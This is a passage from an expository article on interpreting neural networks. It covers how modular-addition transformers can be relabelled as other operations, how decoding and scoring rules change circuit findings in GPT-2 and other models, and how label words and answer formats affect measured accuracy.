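| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than random guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the scores also raises the loss, while removing any other frequency does no harm. The formula performs better than the network it describes, presumably because it leaves out some noise.

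In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues point out that these tests examine each step separately, so small errors could build up from one step to the next. They add tests that replace the first several steps together, and report that the account of this network passes. Their definition of a valid interpretation requires explicit rules for translating activations into symbols. It also assumes that someone has already applied the highest-score rule, or one that takes the top few scores.

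*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how hundreds of crude neurons can produce such clean waves. It studies a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency and gave a noisy signal. Among neurons with the same frequency, the waves were shifted by evenly spread amounts, so most of the noise cancelled when the network added them up, as in a majority vote.

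### Other numbers for the same tokens

So far, token 57 has stood for the number 57. Suppose we instead read each token x as the number ux modulo 113, for some fixed u from 1 to 112. The network still turns tokens a and b into token a + b. We read the inputs as A = ua and B = ub, and the output as u(a + b), which equals A + B, so the network still computes addition modulo 113 under this reading.

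Its frequencies change, however. In the new labels, each wave becomes cos(2π(k/u)(A + B − C)/113), where 1/u is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by u modulo 113. If u is 14, that number is 105, because 14 × 105 = 1,470 = 13 × 113 + 1. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 then become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, counting k and 113 − k as the same frequency because their cosines are equal. The 112 possible values of u give 56 different lists, since u and −u give the same one.

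So the statement that the network uses frequency 14 is true only under one convention for the tokens, but it uses five frequencies under all 112. The ratios between frequencies also stay the same. For instance, 42 is three times 14, and in the new list 3 is three times 1.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this freedom to rescale the labels separately for each neuron so that its frequency becomes 1. Neurons from quite different networks then look much alike. The rescaling is a way to compare neurons, not a reading of a whole network, because no single multiplier turns five different frequencies into 1.

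The random weights at the start of training also affect the frequencies. He and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of their network, that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on each one's initial strength and alignment. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three transformers to add modulo 53 from different starting weights. All three rotated a circle, but at different frequencies. When Schiffman kept training with weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, the number of frequencies climbed towards 26, the maximum for this modulus.

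Unlike multiplying, adding a fixed number s to every label changes the function. The inputs a and b become A = a + s and B = b + s, and the output becomes a + b + s, which equals A + B − s. With s = 1, for example, the network maps 2 and 3 to 4. An interpreter who uses a separate rule for the output can add 2s there instead of s, which makes the output A + B. Similarly, an inverter can be said to copy its input if its input and output are read by different rules.

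There are 113! ways to assign the 113 numbers to the tokens, which is more than 10¹⁸⁴. If inputs and outputs use the same assignment, the function is still addition only under the 112 assignments that multiply every token's number by a fixed nonzero number mod 113. This is because the label of token 1 determines the label of token 2, which is 1 + 1, then that of token 3, and so on. Most of the other assignments give an operation with no name and no short description.

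Even these relabellings cannot make the network pick the larger of two numbers, for example. The larger of 5 and 5 is 5, and the same holds for every number, but only one token in this network gives itself when combined with itself. The possible readings are therefore limited, as they were for the two-input gates.

### Addition read as multiplication

Multiplication is in the same family. For example, a network that adds six tokens' values modulo 6 can be said to multiply modulo 7 if we read each input and output token x as 3^x modulo 7.

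| Token x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3ˣ modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The network combines tokens 2 and 3 into token 5. In the new labels, it combines 2 and 6 into 5, and 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 modulo 7. This works for every pair because adding exponents multiplies the powers.

Power and colleagues noted that when each number is an abstract symbol, a network cannot distinguish addition modulo p − 1 from multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo p, for any prime p. As support, they observed that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of training data. These two tasks do not correspond exactly, because both were modulo 97, and an exact relabelling would pair division modulo 97 with subtraction modulo 96.

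This recipe does not work directly for the network with 113 tokens, because 114 is not prime. But 227 is prime, and exactly 113 of the nonzero numbers modulo 227 are squares. The product of two squares is also a square, and every one of these squares is a power of 4. If token x stands for 4ˣ modulo 227, then tokens 2, 3 and 5 stand for 16, 64 and 116. When the network receives tokens 2 and 3, it outputs token 5, and 16 × 64 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 116 when divided by 227. Under this encoding, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add multiplies squares modulo 227, with the same accuracy.

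In at least one case, the choice of labels misled researchers about how a network works. Earlier teams had found that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer of the same design to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Nguyen then relabelled each number by its *discrete logarithm*, the exponent to which 3 must be raised to give that number modulo 113, and repeated the analysis on the same weights.

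| | Ordinary labels | Discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the look-up table (0 = spread evenly, 1 = all on one frequency) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

With the new labels, the network's mechanism was the same as the one known from addition. Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes, and in about 80% of training runs with different random starts. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) adds a control, modulo 97, which shows that the new labels do not make the frequency pattern more concentrated in every network. Discrete logarithms made the pattern up to 5.9 times as concentrated for multiplication, but for addition they reduced the concentration to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its usual value.

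Nguyen concludes that the transformer "reduces multiplication to addition". This description is natural if we start from ordinary numbers, but it suggests a conversion step that the network doesn't have. The look-up table gives each token its angle directly, as in the addition network. Both networks rotate circles, and the multiplication network seems to take a logarithm first only because of how we label its tokens.

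The relabelling works only if multiplication leaves out zero. In a complete multiplication table, 0 times any number is 0, so when one input is 0, changing the other doesn't change the answer. In a modular addition table, changing only one input always changes the answer, so no relabelling can turn the complete multiplication table into addition. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies transformers trained on complete multiplication tables, with 165 as the main example modulus.

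Power and colleagues also trained a network on a mixed task, x/y when y is odd and x − y when y is even, and it generalised to new pairs. The same token for x therefore has to serve as a number to divide when y is odd and a number to subtract from when y is even. A single set of logarithmic labels would turn the divisions into subtractions, but the original subtractions would no longer follow a simple rule.

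### Sampling, scaling and the lowest score

Changing the decoding rule can be more disruptive than changing the labels. An idealised network that adds modulo 7 with one frequency gives each answer a score of cos(2πd/7), where d is its distance from the right answer. The wrong answers come in pairs, one on either side of the right answer at the same distance, so both answers in a pair get the same score.

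| Distance from a + b | Score | Chance when sampling | Chance with scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 31% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 21% each | 2% each |
| 2 | −0.22 | 9% each | about 0 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 5% each | about 0 |

This network adds perfectly under the highest-score rule. If we instead sample from its probabilities, it is right 31% of the time and off by one 42% of the time, so hardly anyone would call it an adder. The sum can still be recovered by sampling many times on the same question, since the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

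Multiplying all the scores by ten, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.1, raises sampling accuracy to 96% without changing which answer scores highest. So anyone who claims that a network adds when we sample from it has to state the scale of the scores.

Training tends to increase this scale. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a network gives the right answer the highest score on every training example, multiplying all the scores by any constant above 1 lowers the loss. In the example above, the loss falls from 1.18 to 0.05. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), this kind of scaling dominates training after the network reaches 100% training accuracy. After that point, the function computed under the highest-score rule hardly changes, but sampled answers are correct more and more often.

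For the network trained on addition modulo 113, the two rules give almost the same results. Its loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means that sampling at the ordinary temperature would give a wrong answer less than once in four million draws, on average. The choice of rule matters for networks with smaller scores, or when someone raises the temperature.

We could also choose the answer with the lowest score. Modulo 7, the answers 3 above and 3 below the sum tie at −0.90, so the network computes no function under this rule without a way to break ties. The rule can work with an even modulus. Modulo 6, for example, only one answer lies opposite the right one on the circle, so the network computes a + b + 3. The scores alone don't exclude this rule, though nobody would choose it in practice. The highest-score rule comes from training, which rewards a high score for the right answer.

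### Clock and Pizza

Two networks with the same conventions and the same function can still use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared two transformers that add modulo 59. Both use one token per number and the highest-score rule, and place the numbers on circles. One has ordinary attention, and the other has constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so just adds the vectors.

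The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the mechanism described above, which the team called the *Clock* because it adds angles. For the network with constant attention, they proposed a different algorithm, the *Pizza*, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. If those positions are at angles x and y, the midpoint lies in the direction (x + y)/2 or directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify that line. It can do this with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and when t is the midpoint's angle, cos 2t equals cos(x + y). Feed-forward neurons can compute absolute values easily, whereas the Clock requires multiplication.

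On a single circle, the Clock's score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59). The Pizza's score is the same expression multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|. This factor approaches zero when the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the centre is the midpoint of both 3 and 9 and 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums.

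With an odd modulus, the extra factor is never exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic both formulas give the highest score to a + b for every pair. If we sample the answer instead of taking the highest score, an idealised Clock in the example modulo 7 is right 31% of the time on every pair. An idealised Pizza matches this when a = b, but is right only 18% of the time when a and b differ by 3, little better than guessing.

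Zhong and colleagues used several measures to distinguish the two real networks. *Gradient symmetry* compares how the scores respond to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In a Pizza the responses should match, because the network only adds the two vectors. *Distance irrelevance* runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the right answer's score depends heavily on a − b. They also cut each look-up table down to three circles and tested what was left.

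| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the team isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. None of these results depends on the multiplier u, because multiplying the labels by u only reorders the possible differences a − b. This relabelling therefore cannot turn a Pizza into a Clock.

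Networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other as the strength of attention varied between the two designs. There were also other solutions, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy placed the numbers on circles.

McCracken and colleagues later argued that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a rough group of candidates, and the right answer is the only candidate in every group.

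This account can be tested, unlike an algorithm described so loosely that it would fit any network that adds. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the team's measurements on Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention matched this. In multilayer networks without attention, the team could also replace every neuron with simple waves and keep 100% accuracy.

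Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the Clock occurs naturally. They downloaded the two original networks and examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the circle the Clock predicts. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation. Across 703 trained models, networks with constant and with ordinary attention had nearly indistinguishable patterns. A design that keeps the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them gave a doughnut shape.

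Part of the conflict with Nanda and colleagues may arise because the two teams examined different parts of the network. The 2023 work found cosines and sines of a + b in the neurons' outputs, whereas the disc is in their inputs, before the neurons apply their non-linear function. This doesn't explain the whole conflict, because the 2023 work also found products of waves in two of the four attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step.

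The differences in gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance also remain despite the new findings. Whether they amount to two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail we want an algorithm to include. The shape of the neurons' inputs is a more straightforward question, and the 2025 evidence on it counts strongly against a pure Clock.

### What favours calling it addition

The network is naturally described as adding modulo 113 because its training data came from sums. But it received only token numbers, and a program that multiplies squares modulo 227 could write the same training file by labelling the successive powers of 4 (1, 4, 16 and so on) as tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on. Training on that file from the same starting weights would produce the same network, so nothing in the file favours addition over multiplication.

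The data are even less help in choosing a multiplier. If we multiply every number in a complete table of sums by u, each true sum becomes another true sum, and the table as a whole is unchanged. We therefore cannot determine from the table which token stands for 1, and must rely on the numbering in the training program.

The data do contain a cyclic order, whether we call the operation addition, multiplication of squares or rotation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces how a two-layer network learns the waves during training. The statistics that drive the early updates are cyclic shifts, which move every token a fixed number of places around a circle, and waves are the natural components of such shifts.

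If the inputs have a size, however, exchanging two labels is more than a relabelling, because it changes the quantities fed into the network. The network itself then gives us some reason to prefer one assignment. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, trained simple networks on plain numbers, so that 57 was a larger input than 56. These networks learned modular addition but failed to generalise on modular multiplication. When the team added a look-up table with a separate vector for each number, the networks learned both.

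Simplicity rules out most of the rivals, because nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁴ possible assignments can only be stated as a list of 113 entries. The usual assignment is a single short rule, "token x stands for x". But "token x stands for 4ˣ modulo 227" is only slightly longer, and we can reasonably count only that small difference against it. Simplicity also doesn't clearly favour the original labels over their multiples. To describe the 44 neurons with frequency 14 most simply, we would multiply every label by 14, which would give those neurons frequency 1.

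The remaining candidate for settling what the network computes is how people use it. Researchers enter whole numbers and check the answers against sums modulo 113, so for them the network adds. A cryptographer working with squares modulo 227 could use the same weights to multiply, and an engineer could connect the output to a dial with 113 positions and use it to combine rotations. None of them would be wrong about the network. The usual label, addition, is right because the makers of this toy network use it to add, and hardly anyone else uses it.

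## Language models read as number comparers and as classifiers

A language model's tokens come from human text, so they are easier to read than the modular-addition network's. But the language model's outputs are harder to read, because it scores tens of thousands of tokens at once and many of them can belong to the same answer.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit continuation above 32 makes sense here, and they tested whether the model gives those continuations more probability than the rest. They generated 10,000 such sentences, using 120 nouns for things that last, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage".

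### Why the years had to split in two

GPT-2's tokenizer keeps common strings whole and splits rarer ones. It splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", but 1700 has its own token, as do the years of the twentieth century. The token "17" is therefore never followed by "00" in ordinary text. A low score for "00" after "17" may only reflect how the tokenizer encodes 1700, not whether 1700 comes before 1732.

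Hanna and colleagues therefore left out every year that is a single token. They also never used the first or last remaining year of a century as the start year, so each sentence had at least one right and one wrong answer. The start years they kept ended in 02 to 98.

This restriction probably doesn't hide a failure. When the team also removed the final "17", the model could continue with either a century or a whole year. Valid continuations still received about 89% of its probability, counting only the 100 most likely tokens.

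### Many right answers and one top score

"Greater than 32" is a relation, and 67 two-digit endings satisfy it. To measure whether GPT-2 respects the relation, Hanna and colleagues pooled the probabilities. If s is the ending of the start year and p_y is the probability of the ending y, their *probability difference* is

(sum of p_y for all y > s) − (sum of p_y for all y ≤ s).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817. If all the probability went to two-digit endings, that average would mean about 91% on later years and 9% on the rest.

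Under the highest-score rule, GPT-2 computes one plausible end year for each sentence. That year was later than the start year in every case, but a network that always answered 99 would do equally well, since no start year ended in anything above 98. This result should not be read as better than 0.817, because the rule does not test whether GPT-2 separates the later years from the earlier ones.

The two rules can also disagree. Suppose the start year ends in 32, and a model gives 30 a probability of 0.10 and each of the 18 endings from 33 to 50 a probability of 0.05. Under the highest-score rule the answer is 30, which is wrong, but under the pooled rule the probability difference is 0.80 in favor of later years. If the model instead gives 33 a probability of 0.10 and ten earlier endings 0.09 each, the top answer is right but the probability difference is −0.80. GPT-2 does well on both measures,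 which strengthens the claim that "GPT-2 computes greater-than". The claim fits most naturally with the pooled rule, though, because only that rule takes all the later years into account.

Pooling doesn't rule out the network that always answers 99 either, since its probability difference would be the maximum of 1. The team therefore added a second measure, *cutoff sharpness*, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. For the constant network, this is zero for every start year except 98. GPT-2 averaged 6.0%, and its probabilities jumped at a boundary that moved with the start year, which is good evidence that the model uses the start year.

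A pure comparer would not favor 33 over 99, but GPT-2 assigns lower probabilities to years more than about 15 to 20 years after the start year. Wars and pilgrimages rarely last longer than that, and the model presumably learned this from its training text. "Later, but not by too much" describes its scores better than "later". The pooled measure does not reflect this difference because it treats all later years alike.

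### The parts that do the comparing

Hanna and colleagues looked for the mechanism using *path patching*, an interchange intervention limited to chosen routes through the network. They copied each sentence and changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. They then ran the model on the original but fed activations from the copy into one route at a time. After this swap, a part that normally boosts years after 1732 will boost every year after 1701, including many wrong ones. The more the probability difference fell, the more that route mattered.

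The resulting circuit (a subset of the network's parts and connections that accounts for most of its performance on a task) has two stages. Seven attention heads in the middle layers attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. The feed-forward steps of the last four layers then raise the scores of later years. The second and third of these steps raise the scores of all years after the start year, while the fourth raises those of roughly the next fifty.

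When only this circuit received the original sentence and everything else received the 01 version, the probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. Swapping the two inputs gave −36.6%. No single neuron makes the comparison, but in the feed-forward step the team studied most closely, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together approximated it.

The circuit also works on some other prompts, such as one about a price that "ranges from $1732 to $17". But GPT-2 uses the same circuit, and still predicts later years, after "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where only earlier years make sense. So if the domain includes such sentences, we can still say "this circuit boosts larger numbers", but not "GPT-2 picks a year that makes the sentence true". Given "17YY is smaller than 17", with a number in place of YY, the model repeats that number,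 using other parts of the network.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the circuit relies on a number line. Its input activations are ordered by year, but removing the directions that carry this order changed little. They conclude that the mechanism lies between a memorised table and general arithmetic.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the same task with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of GPT-2's feed-forward steps by combining features. It had 589,824 features, only a few of which were active at any time. The researchers selected the most influential features on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then measured how each one changed the score of every end year for every start year.

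They found features that promote large numbers, as expected, but the details differed from the 2023 account. One of the strongest promotes years above about 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years ending in 06 to 14, and a third only for 11. Other features had no obvious connection to comparison. One promotes even numbers after an odd start year, and another promotes multiples of five. One fairly influential feature even favours small numbers.

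Goodfire notes that the narrow features look more like entries in a look-up table than the neurons in the earlier study did. That may be partly due to the method, since choosing features from a single prompt about 1711 will find features that respond to 11. The feature that favours years above 60 would raise the probability difference for most start years without comparing anything, because a year above 60 is usually later than the start year. A high pooled score can therefore come partly from parts that make no comparison.

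Newer models also pass the test. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran 500 such sentences through Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion weights per token. In all three, the top-scoring token was a later year 99.6% of the time. Xu also subtracted the average score of the earlier years from that of the later years, and the difference was between 4.3 and 5.0. Unlike pooling probabilities, averaging scores gives an unlikely year as much weight as a likely one.

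### Two names and a third word

The indirect-object task, in which the model should continue with "Mary" and not "John", has one right answer, but it raises a similar question about decoding. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and measured success mainly by the *score difference*, which is Mary's score minus John's. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small's average score difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

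They also reported the average probability of the right name, which was only 49%. This is compatible with a score difference of 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, because exp(3.56) is about 35. If Mary has 49%, then John has between 1% and 2%, and roughly half of the probability goes to other words. The calculation is approximate because the reported figures are averages, but it shows that the score difference doesn't measure how much probability goes to other words.

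Suppose the scores are 5.4 for "the", 5.0 for "Mary" and 1.5 for "John", with everything else negligible. The probabilities are then about 59%, 40% and 1%. "Mary" scores far higher than "John", yet the model's next word is "the", perhaps as the start of "the cashier".

A third word often comes out on top in one of Xu's three models.

| Model | Right name beats the other name | Right name has the top score | Average score difference |
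|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 99.8% | 90.4% | 4.00 |
| OLMo 1B | 100% | 87.8% | 3.64 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 99.6% | 58.6% | 3.95 |

Judged by the score difference, OLMoE is about as good as Pythia. But on about 41% of the prompts, some function word or punctuation mark outranked both names. The score difference can't reveal this, because the third word's score doesn't enter into it. (Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small puts the right name ahead only 57% of the time. That is hard to square with the 99.3% above, or with the perfect score that GPT-2 Small got when Mueller and colleagues made it choose between the two names, so it may reflect some difference in the set-up.)

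The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on which word a model ranks highest. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had GPT-2 Small write a few tokens after each of 300 prompts and checked whether the first word was the right name. The model got 79.7% of the prompts right overall, but only 3 of 45 when the object being given was "the keys", compared with 236 of 255 for the seven other objects. The failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93% when they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds.

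Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected an internal feature labeled "cryptographic keys", which was active almost only on the keys prompts. Removing it lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%. Another possible cause is that "the" often follows "gave the keys to" in ordinary writing. Their scoring counts "John" and "the" as the same kind of failure, so it doesn't distinguish a model that has confused the two people from one that was about to mention somebody else. Comparing the scores of the two names on those 45 prompts would help tell these two cases apart.

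### How the measure changes which parts seem to matter

The choice of measure also affects what researchers find inside the network. Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object task to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Name mover heads do the last step by copying a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads keep them from copying the subject, John. But two "negative" name movers lower the correct name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

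Whether a study detects the negative heads depends on how it measures a head's effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer became "John", and then restored the original sentence's activations in one head at a time. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They found both negative heads when they measured effects by the score difference, but only one when they used the probability of "Mary".

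One head was missed because Mary's probability in the altered sentence was already down to about 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The cut-off for a negative effect was −0.027, close to that limit, and the missing head scored −0.022. In a harsher version, where three unrelated names replaced the originals, Mary's probability began at 0.0005 and neither negative head showed up. Both still showed up in the score difference, because scores can fall without limit.

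The same change in a token's score can also change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the score multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but a probability of 27% to about 73%. Measured in probability, a head that always adds 2 can therefore look trivial in one sentence and decisive in another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the score difference partly for this reason. The parts of a transformer mostly add to its scores, and a score difference shows each addition at nearly the same size whatever the starting score.

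Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the difference between the two scores can rise either because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell. If the model already strongly favours the wrong name, almost any damage to it will pull the scores closer together and look like an improvement. They advise checking the two scores separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra work once the model has run.

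Accuracy under the highest-score rule has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't change until the top answer does. In Xu's results on OLMoE, removing five name mover heads lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, whereas removing five random heads from the same layers made almost no difference on average. Removing five S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged, which on its own would suggest that these heads do nothing. But it cut the average score difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the right name went from about 52 times as likely as the other name to less than 3 times as likely.

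The greater-than task in OLMo gave a similar result. Removing the five heads that attend most to the start year lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, although it reduced the score difference by nearly 2. In Pythia, removing the corresponding five heads lowered accuracy by 69 points. The three models behave almost identically on the task but depend on these heads to very different degrees.

The choice of measure reflects a disagreement about what the task is. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the scores of all names equally. Such a head doesn't change the difference between Mary and John, and they regard this as an advantage of the measure because the head isn't part of the indirect-object mechanism. That seems right if the task is to choose between Mary and John. But if the task is to write the next word, the model must also favour a name over "the", and the head helps it do that. OLMoE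 fails at this part of the task on 41% of prompts.

The choice of wrong answer also affects which task the model is said to perform. Mueller and colleagues point out that if an experimenter compares the right name, Mary, with a random name that isn't in the sentence, the task becomes distinguishing a name that appears in the sentence from one that doesn't. A model could do that by repeating any name it has seen, without representing who gave what to whom.

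### Words that stand for labels

Names and years appear in the model's vocabulary with their ordinary meanings, but people who use a language model as a classifier have to choose words to represent the classes. To sort film reviews, for example, they may add "It was" after the review and compare the scores of "great" and "terrible" as the next word. If "great" scores higher, they record the review as positive. The output-to-label mapping is {great → positive, terrible → negative}. Researchers often call such a mapping a verbaliser.

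The choice of label words is partly arbitrary. Suppose that after a lukewarm review a model gives "great" a probability of 0.10, "good" 0.15, "terrible" 0.12 and "bad" 0.06. The review is classified as negative if the label words are "great" and "terrible", but as positive if they are "good" and "bad". If we pool the synonyms, it's positive by 0.25 to 0.18. In the earlier example with "yes", "no" and "nope", the answer changed only when we pooled synonyms, but here using a different pair of words is enough to change it.

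In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2021) tested how much the choice of label words matters when a model can adapt to them. They trained RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks, on 16 film reviews per class, using various label words.

| Word for positive | Word for negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| great | terrible | 92.7% |
| good | bad | 92.5% |
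| cat | dog | 91.5% |
| dog | cat | 86.2% |
| terrible | great | 83.2% |

Since they trained the model separately for each pair, these are five different networks. If they had only swapped the first network's labels, its accuracy would have dropped to 7.3%, because every right answer would have become wrong and vice versa. Instead, training on 32 reviews largely reversed how the model used the two words. This reversal was still harder to train than outputting "cat" for a good film, which suggests that the ordinary meanings of "great" and "terrible" interfered with the training.

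Synonyms cause more trouble when the answers are phrases. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call the problem *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include a whirlpool bath and a puddle. A language model may well give a high probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", though the two mean nearly the same thing, and a poor answer with no such competitor can receive a higher probability.

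Pooling would require a list of every way to say "bath". Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral lead-in without the question. Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.002 with the question and 0.001 without it, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 with it and 0.00001 without it. The plain comparison favours "puddle". The corrected rule favours "whirlpool bath", because the question makes that phrase 100 times as likely and "puddle" only twice as likely.

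This correction gave fairly consistent gains on multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of all sizes. The divisor depends only on the option and the lead-in, so it can't hold any information about the particular question. This eases the worry that the decoding rule, now more complicated, is solving the task. A bigger concern is that the correction doesn't always help. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2023) found that listing the options in the prompt, together with a single worked example, removed most of the competition. But for some models, this change to the prompt or the correction made accuracy worse.

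### The first token and the written answer

Test designers often avoid competing phrases by labelling the options A to D and comparing the scores of the four letters at the first position of the answer. This works well if the model is about to write a letter. Mueller and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:", and on school science questions the accuracies of Llama, Gemma and Qwen changed by at most one percentage point when the top letter was taken instead of the top token overall. GPT-2 Small's accuracy rose with this change, but only to about the level of guessing, as on the colour questions.

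Comparing the scores of A, B, C and D at the first token is less reliable for chat models, because a chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "My answer is C". In the second case the first token is "My", and the letter with the highest score at that position may not be C.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two readings conflict. They gave chat models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its text. The two disagreed in over 60% of cases for some models. Conflicts were especially common in models trained heavily on conversation or safety. They persisted even when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. First-token scoring also cannot record a refusal, because one of the four letters always has the highest score.

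*Look at the Text* (2024), from the same research group, later compared how stable each kind of answer was under changes such as reordering the options. Where the two readings often disagreed, the written answers were more stable. This is evidence that the written answer is the better guide to what the model has chosen, though a stable answer can still be wrong. A simpler reason to prefer the text is that users read it and never see the first-token scores.

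Reading an answer from a model's text requires its own conventions for extracting it. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), by Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, reports that the usual extraction methods tend to underestimate models, and that language models make systematic errors when they extract the answers. Requiring a strict answer format makes extraction easier but can interfere with the model's reasoning. The gap between first-token scores and written answers probably matters more for models that write out long working before they answer, because their first-token scores come before most of the computation that leads to the answer.

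### Labels that the prompt defines

In all the cases so far, the experimenter or a scoring program supplied the mapping from words to labels. A prompt can also supply it. Someone can show a model several reviews with the labels swapped, "negative" after each good review and "positive" after each bad one, and then ask it to label a new review. The mapping is now part of the network's input, and the network has to apply it to label the new review consistently with the examples.

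This makes relabelling testable. Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews correctly under the ordinary labels. If we swap the labels ourselves, its accuracy becomes 10% by definition, and we don't need to run it again. If the examples in the prompt swap them, the model has new input, so we have to run it to find out its accuracy. Scored against the ordinary labels, a model that ignores the examples will stay near 90%, while one that follows them will fall towards 10%.

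Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Small models largely ignored the exchanged labels and kept using the words in their ordinary senses, while large models could follow the examples. One large model, InstructGPT's text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% accuracy with ordinary labels to 22.5% when all the labels in the prompt were exchanged. That score is far below chance, which is evidence that the model could follow the exchanged labels. Further training on instructions made models better at using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it increased their reliance on ordinary meanings even more.

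Examples with exchanged labels are a better test of whether a model uses the labels than examples with ordinary ones. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models examples with random labels and found that accuracy barely fell on a range of tasks. So a model that answers correctly after correctly labelled examples may have made little use of the labels and relied on what the words usually mean.

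Multiple-choice questions are a milder version of the same test. B doesn't stand for "black" in ordinary English, so the model has to get the connection from the prompt. Mueller and colleagues replaced the option labels A to D in both the colour questions and the easier science questions with either the numbers 1 to 4 or random letters such as D, H, M and E.

| Model | A to D | 1 to 4 | Random letters |
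|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 79% | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 73% | 66% | 26% |

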